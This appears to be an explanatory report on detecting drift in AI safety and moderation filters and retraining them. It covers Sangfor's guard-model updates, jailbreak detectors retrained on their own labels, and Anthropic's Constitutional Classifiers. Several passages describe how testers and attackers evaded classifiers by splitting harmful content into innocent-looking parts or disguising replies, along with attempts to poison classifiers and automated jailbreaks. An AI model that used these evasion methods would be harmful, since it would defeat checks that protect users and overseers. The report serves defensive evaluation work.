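While staff investigate an alarm, the filter can pass doubtful messages to human reviewers. Leong tested conformal abstention, which uses labelled messages to decide which cases are doubtful. For each labelled message, the system calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then finds a cutoff q such that about 90% of these values are at or below q. For a new message, the system keeps every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most q. The filter abstains if both labels remain or neither does.

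If the cutoff q is 0.3, a message with an 80% probability of being harmful keeps only the label "harmful", because the value for that label is 0.2 and the value for the other label is 0.8. If the probability is 60%, the values are 0.4 and 0.6. Both are above the cutoff, so the message keeps neither label and a person decides.

The labels kept for a message should include the correct one about 90% of the time, but only while new messages resemble the labelled ones. A drift alarm is a reason to doubt that they still do. On Leong's paraphrased prompts, the share of messages whose kept labels included the correct one fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa and from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard. Giving more weight to labelled messages that resembled the new traffic raised DeBERTa's share to 78.5% but Llama Guard's by only 1.5 points. On the jailbreak collection, the same correction with simplified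 embeddings raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5%.

The labelled messages in this test were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so part of the fall came from that difference rather than from the wording. Leong also did not report how often the filter abstained. That rate matters because a system that kept both labels for every message would always include the right one, but it would send every message to reviewers.

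### Labelling a sample after an alarm

People have to label recent messages to find out whether the filter has become less accurate, and for whom. A random sample is enough to estimate the false positive rate, because most messages are harmless. But it usually contains too few harmful messages to give a good estimate of how many the filter misses. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, for example, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one.

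The company therefore needs a second sample from places where missed harm is more likely, such as user reports and messages on which two classifiers disagree. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, 5% of messages were malicious and the labelling budget covered 5% of the messages collected after an alarm. A random sample was 4% malicious. When they spent up to half of the budget on messages on which the classifiers disagreed, the malicious share rose to 48%, and the retrained system's F1 was 0.84 instead of 0.66.

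Such a sample exaggerates how common harm is, so analysts must weight each message by how many it represents. If the company labels 200 of 2,000 disagreements, each one counts for 10 messages. If it labels 500 of the other 998,000 messages, each counts for 1,996, so a single missed threat among them would add 1,996 to the estimate. An estimate that depends on one or two such messages is too unstable to act on.

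The company also has to measure results separately for each community, because an overall false positive rate can hide a higher rate for speakers of one dialect. A random sample of 1,000 harmless messages might include only 100 from a smaller community, half of what Sabadin and colleagues recommend per group, so the company would have to label more of that community's messages before relying on the rate for that group. It similarly has to break down missed messages by type of harm, since a filter may still catch threats after it has stopped catching fraud.

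The table lists some patterns that the company might find and a likely explanation for each.

| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stored messages get different scores from before | A software or model update |
| Error rates are steady within every community, but the mix of messages has changed | A new topic or an influx of users |
| The filter flags more harmless messages from one community | New slang, or a dialect that the training data lacked |
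| Harmless messages use altered spellings of words that the filter penalises | Benign avoidance |
| The filter misses more of one type of harm, starting soon after a change to the filter | Adversarial drift |

Several of these can happen at once, and the last two can involve the same word, such as "unalive". Annotators should therefore record whether a message is harmful separately from whether its author seems to have disguised the wording.

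## Retraining filters on live traffic

If the labelled messages show that a filter has become less accurate, the company has to correct it. Editing a written policy is quick, but in Chance and Chang's test it mostly made the model more lenient. Retraining can teach a filter new distinctions if the new labels are right. People can supply those labels, a language model can write examples on request, or the filter can label new messages itself.

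Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that combines human decisions with generated examples. Since April 2026, the Chinese technology company Sangfor has used it as the main way to update its guard model, which screens requests to its customers' AI systems and those systems' replies. The guard model is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and its first version was trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. Before April, each new threat took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours, during which they labelled examples by hand and retrained the model several times. They could handle three or four threats a month.

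### From novelty score to human decision

Sangfor's filter can miss familiar kinds of harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style, such as role-play, or new kinds written in ordinary language. Staff look for new styles in customer reports, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They mostly learn of new harms from customers, such as a bank that notices the filter letting through requests for help with gambling.

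For harms that nobody has reported, the system calculates a novelty score. It converts each message into an embedding and finds the ten training messages with the most similar embeddings. The score of a message x is

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, x′))

where the sum runs over those ten messages, and cos(x, x′) is the similarity of two embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. If the average similarity is 0.7, the score is 0.3.

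The system scores every training message against the rest of the training data and sets the cutoff at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of messages, or 10,000 in every million, would therefore exceed the cutoff even if traffic had not changed. To account for this, the system groups similar messages and shows staff only groups of at least 30. Staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, benign drift or noise.

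A person has to decide whether each group of novel messages is harmful, because 30 posts in a dialect missing from the data could form a group just as easily as 30 requests for help with fraud. Ming and colleagues do not report how many groups staff placed in each category, so it is unclear how often novel messages were harmless.

They also don't describe any retraining for benign drift. An update starts when staff recognise a group as harmful, but nothing in the described process corrects the filter when it keeps flagging a group that staff recognise as harmless slang. A company that copied the system could add this step by collecting real examples of the slang, having its speakers confirm that the examples are harmless, and including them in the next update.

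A wrong decision at this stage would be hard to undo. Staff write a description of the threat and attach at least 30 examples, and the system turns these into about 4,000 training examples. The automatic checks that follow rely on the same description, so they would probably repeat any misunderstanding in it instead of catching it. Security staff may well misunderstand slang, since professional moderators in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study recognised only 38% of the possible harms in young people's expressions.

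Human confirmation also makes the system harder to manipulate, which is one reason Sangfor keeps it. The 4chan users behind "Operation Google" hoped to poison classifiers with misleading examples. If every group of 30 similar messages automatically started an update, a few people could trigger one in minutes.

### Harmless examples in the new style

After staff confirm a threat, several large language models write the training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new style, the system draws on a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless plainly worded requests. It rewrites some of each in the new style and keeps their original labels.

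The harmless half prevents the filter from treating the style itself as a sign of harm. Suppose that the training data contained 2,000 harmful requests in classical Chinese and no harmless ones. Then

P(harmful | classical Chinese) = 2,000 / 2,000 = 1

and the filter could label every one of them correctly just by recognising classical Chinese. It might then flag a student's question about a poem. With 2,000 harmless requests in the same style, the probability falls to one half, so the style no longer helps and the filter has to learn from what each request asks for.

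If all the harmless examples were about safe subjects, the filter could still learn to flag any sensitive subject in classical Chinese. The system therefore requires 20% to 30% of the harmless examples for a new style, and all of those for a new kind of harm, to be close to the boundary with harmful ones. In the gambling update, harmful examples helped people bet or cheat, while harmless ones discouraged gambling or asked how banks can detect illegal transfers.

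Training a filter on both harmless and harmful uses of a disguised term could reduce the risk that it learns to treat every such term as harmful. A company adding "unalive" to its training data, for example, would include mourners' posts as well as messages urging someone towards self-harm. Real posts would be better than generated ones, because a language model may not write the way mourners do.

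A filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples can still flag too many harmless posts. If only 1% of real posts with a word are harmful, the filter will overestimate the chance of harm when the rest of the post is ambiguous. The company would need to set its flagging threshold on a labelled sample of live posts, where the proportions are realistic.

### Rebalancing around the filter's errors

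Before retraining, the current filter labels each generated example eight times, with some randomness in its answers. An example counts as hard if the filter mislabels it at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones so that the new version does not lose what the old one could do.

The number of easy examples depends on which label the filter handles better. On the better side, the system adds up to half as many easy examples as there are hard ones, and on the other side up to a quarter as many. For role-play, the old filter caught nearly all harmful requests but flagged most of the harmless ones in the test. The totals that Ming and colleagues report imply roughly this selection from the 4,000 examples:

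| Role-play examples | Hard, all kept | Easy, kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,104 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Harmful | 570 | 285 | 855 |
| All | 1,674 | 561 | 2,235 |

The filter had been flagging too many harmless requests, so they made up most of its new training examples. For two threats, the next table shows the percentages of harmful test messages caught and harmless ones flagged with each selection of training examples.

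| Training examples | Gambling, caught | Gambling, flagged | Role-play, caught | Role-play, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old filter) | 42.6 | 17.8 | 97.4 | 66.9 |
| All 4,000 | 96.9 | 2.0 | 97.6 | 1.4 |
| Hard only | 89.9 | 8.8 | 89.4 | 3.1 |
| Hard and some easy | 98.9 | 1.5 | 97.7 | 1.7 |

Training on hard examples alone gave worse results, but training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as the more careful selection. These last two versions differed by only two wrongly flagged messages on each threat, so the selection saves computing time without clearly improving accuracy.

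The fall in role-play false positives from 66.9% to 1.7% is good evidence that an update can stop a filter from penalising a style. The drop probably overstates the benefit to ordinary users, because Sangfor built the test sets partly from harmless messages that its filter had wrongly flagged. Ming and colleagues give false positive rates for only two of their six threats, and none for ordinary traffic. On six general benchmarks, the change in F1 from the first version to the last ranged from −0.2 to +3.0 points, so the updates did no obvious damage elsewhere.

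### The release test

The system decides whether to release a new version from its F1 on the new threat and on earlier ones:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new examples and tries again.
- If it is at least 95%, and F1 on no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, the system releases the new version.
- Otherwise, the model goes through an extra stage of training that penalises missed harm more heavily than false positives, and then repeats the test.

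After two failures, staff take over.

F1 alone is a weak safeguard for harmless users. The role-play test set contains 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless messages. A version that caught every harmful message could wrongly flag 132 harmless ones, about a fifth, and still reach an F1 of 95%. The released version did far better, but only a separate limit on false positives would guarantee that.

Sangfor trains each version from the original base model on all the examples kept so far. If an update goes wrong, Sangfor can go back to the previous version, which was not trained on the bad examples. Scores on early threats stayed steady. F1 for classical Chinese was 96.7% after its own update and 96.2% after five more.

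### Update time and coverage

An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. Staff spend two hours confirming the threat and preparing the evidence. Generating the examples takes five hours, checking them takes three, and training the model takes six. These figures exclude the time before anyone notices the threat, which could be much longer.

Between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and the system handled 14 of them without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the language models that write the examples, which are weak in such languages.

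One failure is weak evidence, but the explanation would apply to many languages and dialects. Sabadin and colleagues had already found that guard models performed close to chance in romanised Hindi. If updates depend on generated text, speakers of well-documented languages will get better filters within a day, while others wait for staff to label examples by hand. The gap in filter quality could widen with each update.

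The paper has no results by dialect or community, and most of its scores combine Chinese and English, so it cannot show whether the updates made the filter harsher on any particular group. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there, so the vendor helped evaluate its own product. The team released nine test sets, which others can use to check part of the results. The filter's final version scored 92% to 97% on the three sets that recreate other researchers' published attacks, but those sets contain only harmful messages and cannot reveal false positives.

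The meaning of "harmful" also depends on where Sangfor operates. Its categories include subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. Staff said the classical-Chinese style uses historical analogy, which is also a traditional way of criticising the present indirectly. A system that can learn a new style in 16 hours could start blocking coded political criticism as quickly as it blocks requests for help with fraud.

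*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a simpler trigger that starts an update when a prompt looks unlike the training data. It identified unknown jailbreaks with an F1 of 96.1%. When Ming and colleagues compared it with their own system, it scored 93% to 94% on the three unfamiliar styles but never started an update for two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary sentences. The comparison comes from a competitor, but one would expect this weakness in a trigger based on unfamiliarity.

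### Retraining on a detector's own labels

A company could avoid most human labelling by letting the filter label its own training data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They took 3,000 of the jailbreaks from a site where users shared and voted on them, choosing ten for each day and favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. Most of the other jailbreaks came from forums. The harmless prompts came from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

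The researchers trained a detector based on a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on one month of human-labelled prompts. Each week, the latest version of the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data and retrained it, treating those labels as correct. The table gives the results at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
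| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% |

Without retraining, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human labels. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's detector could label almost all of the next week's prompts correctly.

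The test was easier than much real moderation. The 3,000 prompts from the sharing site used only 76 different jailbreaks, so each one appeared about 39 times on average, with a different harmful request attached. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, so the changes in their data were not adversarial drift in Sethi and Kantardzic's sense.

They also assumed that the correct label for a given message never changes. In the notation of the first section, P(X) can change but P(y | X) cannot. This assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks but not for code words or reclaimed slurs. If an innocent word becomes a term of abuse, a detector that labels its own data will keep labeling it innocent, and each retraining will add more examples with the outdated label.

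### How early mistakes reinforce themselves

Suppose a harmless new phrase appears in 100 posts and the filter wrongly flags 60 of them. Those 60 enter the training data labeled as harmful, and the other 40 as harmless. After retraining, a filter that judged posts only by the phrase would estimate a 60% chance of harm. If another 100 posts used the phrase the next week, a filter with a 50% threshold would flag all of them, and they would enter the training data as harmful too.

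If the filter had wrongly flagged only 40 of the first 100 posts, the same process would have removed the error, because most of the labels would have been right. Retraining a filter on its own labels can therefore reduce or increase its errors, depending on whether most of those labels are right. Real filters also use the rest of the post, so the effect would usually be weaker.

The risk is greatest for groups whose messages the filter already often misclassifies. One of Sap and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged nearly half of harmless tweets in African American English. Such a classifier probably flags some common phrases of the dialect more than half the time, and retraining it on its own labels could make it flag them every time.

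Piet and colleagues do not report results by dialect, so their low overall false positive rate does not rule this out.

The detector's own labels worked badly in some conditions. The next table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
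| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0 | 96.3 | 99.7 |
| One month of initial labels, only the last layer retrained weekly | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

In the last three rows, the detector that learned from its own labels did slightly worse than one that was never updated. Most of these results come from single runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. The larger gap between the detector's labels and human ones is more convincing. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining still helped the detector that had started with one week of labels.

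To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least certain about. Its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. Sangfor's system also concentrates on examples that are difficult for its filter, but it gets their labels from the original requests and a separate check. When a detector labels its own data, it is most likely to mislabel the cases it is least certain about. A company with a limited labelling budget should therefore have people label those cases first.

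The retrained detector's most serious failure was on two kinds of automated attack that were missing from its training data. It caught only 10% and 14% of the successful jailbreaks from these attacks. It would label the rest as harmless, so further retraining on those labels could make them harder to detect.

To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system checks whether the suspicious part of the prompt also makes a test model answer other harmful requests. This caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks. Slang should rarely trigger the system, because an unfamiliar phrase does not normally make a chatbot break its rules. Its false positive rate was still 1%, and the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts, not to retrain the detector automatically. It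 works only for jailbreaks, since hate speech need not change a chatbot's behavior.

### Updates to Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution" of written rules about allowed and prohibited content. To change what a classifier flags, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

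That version checked requests and replies separately. Testers got past it with two broad kinds of evasion: splitting harmful content into innocent-looking parts and disguising the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that reads each reply together with the request. This helps with ordinary words used as a code, because the request may reveal what they mean. A first check that takes little compute covers all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, so a mistaken flag at the first stage does not by itself block anyone.

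Anthropic tested the new version in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live messages but its decisions do not affect users. This is useful before any release because it shows how an update performs on current language. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the classifier would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original system. The paper, however, defines it as the share of all queries refused, which includes correct refusals. Since almost all queries are harmless, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, which is still very low.

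The 87% drop is less certain because the two rates come from different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a system of the older design that refused 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These systems guarded different models, so their traffic may have differed too.

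The updates to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 covered more subjects and had larger effects on harmless use. At the release in June, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Anthropic later explained that it had chosen a larger safety margin than for earlier models.

A jailbreak then led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic added a new classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. But Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Harmless examples in the training data may reduce these false positives, but evidently do not always eliminate them.

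The August biology update aimed instead to divert fewer harmless requests. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses into the rules. Retraining then cut diversions by about 85%. The company still blocks professional research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

For such requests, Anthropic now relies partly on information about the user. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply for access to a model with fewer safeguards. Applicants choose to identify themselves, which is much less intrusive than guessing users' identities from their biographies. People who don't belong to an organisation may find it harder to qualify.

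None of the rates above come with a breakdown by language or dialect.

### Version records and fixed test sets

Retraining changes the scores of messages whose meaning has stayed the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a list of changes or letting them stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues say that Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group and said that not every update could be covered there.

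In one test, researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed in the other direction. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies a drop from about 20,000 to about 10,000. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

Someone comparing an old published score with a new one might have concluded that language models had become less toxic, when part of the difference came from Perspective's retraining. The retraining may have been an improvement, since slurs and coded language had changed. But without the old version and a description of the changes, outsiders could not tell whether Perspective was flagging less harmless text or missing more abuse.

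The problem will outlast Perspective, since Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation filter under a name that always refers to the latest model, so the model can change while the name stays the same. They released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed baseline for later comparisons. For future tools, they recommend numbered versions, separate results for each language, outside audits, and a public record of what the developer changed in response.

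A company that keeps its old versions can separate the effects of language change from those of retraining. Suppose that it tests two versions of a filter on harmless messages from two periods and finds these false positive rates:

| | Messages from January | Messages from June |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| June version | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The January version did worse on June's messages, so the traffic had changed in a way that hurt harmless users. Retraining reversed almost all of this decline, but the new version made a few more errors on older language. If the company had only each version's rate at release, it would see 1.0% and 1.1% and might think nothing had changed.

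The same comparison would make claims about progress easier to check. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that false positives from its weapons classifiers have fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers. That is a large improvement if both versions judged the same messages, but a change in the traffic or the threshold could account for some of the drop.

A useful version record would include the model, its training data, the threshold and any written policy or prompt, since a change to any of these can alter decisions. Fixed test sets also need dated labels. If an ordinary word has become a term of abuse, a test with last year's labels will count a correct new decision as an error. The company should keep the old label to compare with past results and add a new one to assess current decisions.

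### Appeals as test data

Appeals provide recent messages whose authors say the filter was wrong, which a fixed test set lacks. If a reviewer agrees and restores a post, the company has a confirmed false positive. It can run all such posts through each new version of the filter before release. If the new version flags them again, the retraining has brought back an old mistake.

For this to work, the company has to store the post, the reviewer's decision and the version of the filter that flagged the post, and it needs permission to keep the text. Reviewers' decisions can also correct the labels that a filter has given its own training data. But they should not be the only source of labels, because a reviewer who misunderstands a dialect will reject valid appeals from its speakers.

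The number of appeals is a poor measure of a filter's accuracy. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two communities, and 30% of authors appeal in one and 5% in the other. The company will receive 300 valid appeals from the first community and 50 from the second for the same number of mistakes. A fall in appeals after an update could mean that the filter has improved or that people have stopped appealing. Appeals also provide almost no information about missed harm, because people rarely report their own abusive posts when a filter misses them.

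A company therefore still needs to label samples of messages that nobody has appealed. It can add the errors it finds there to the fixed test set, so each new version of the filter has to handle the language of every earlier period as well as its own.
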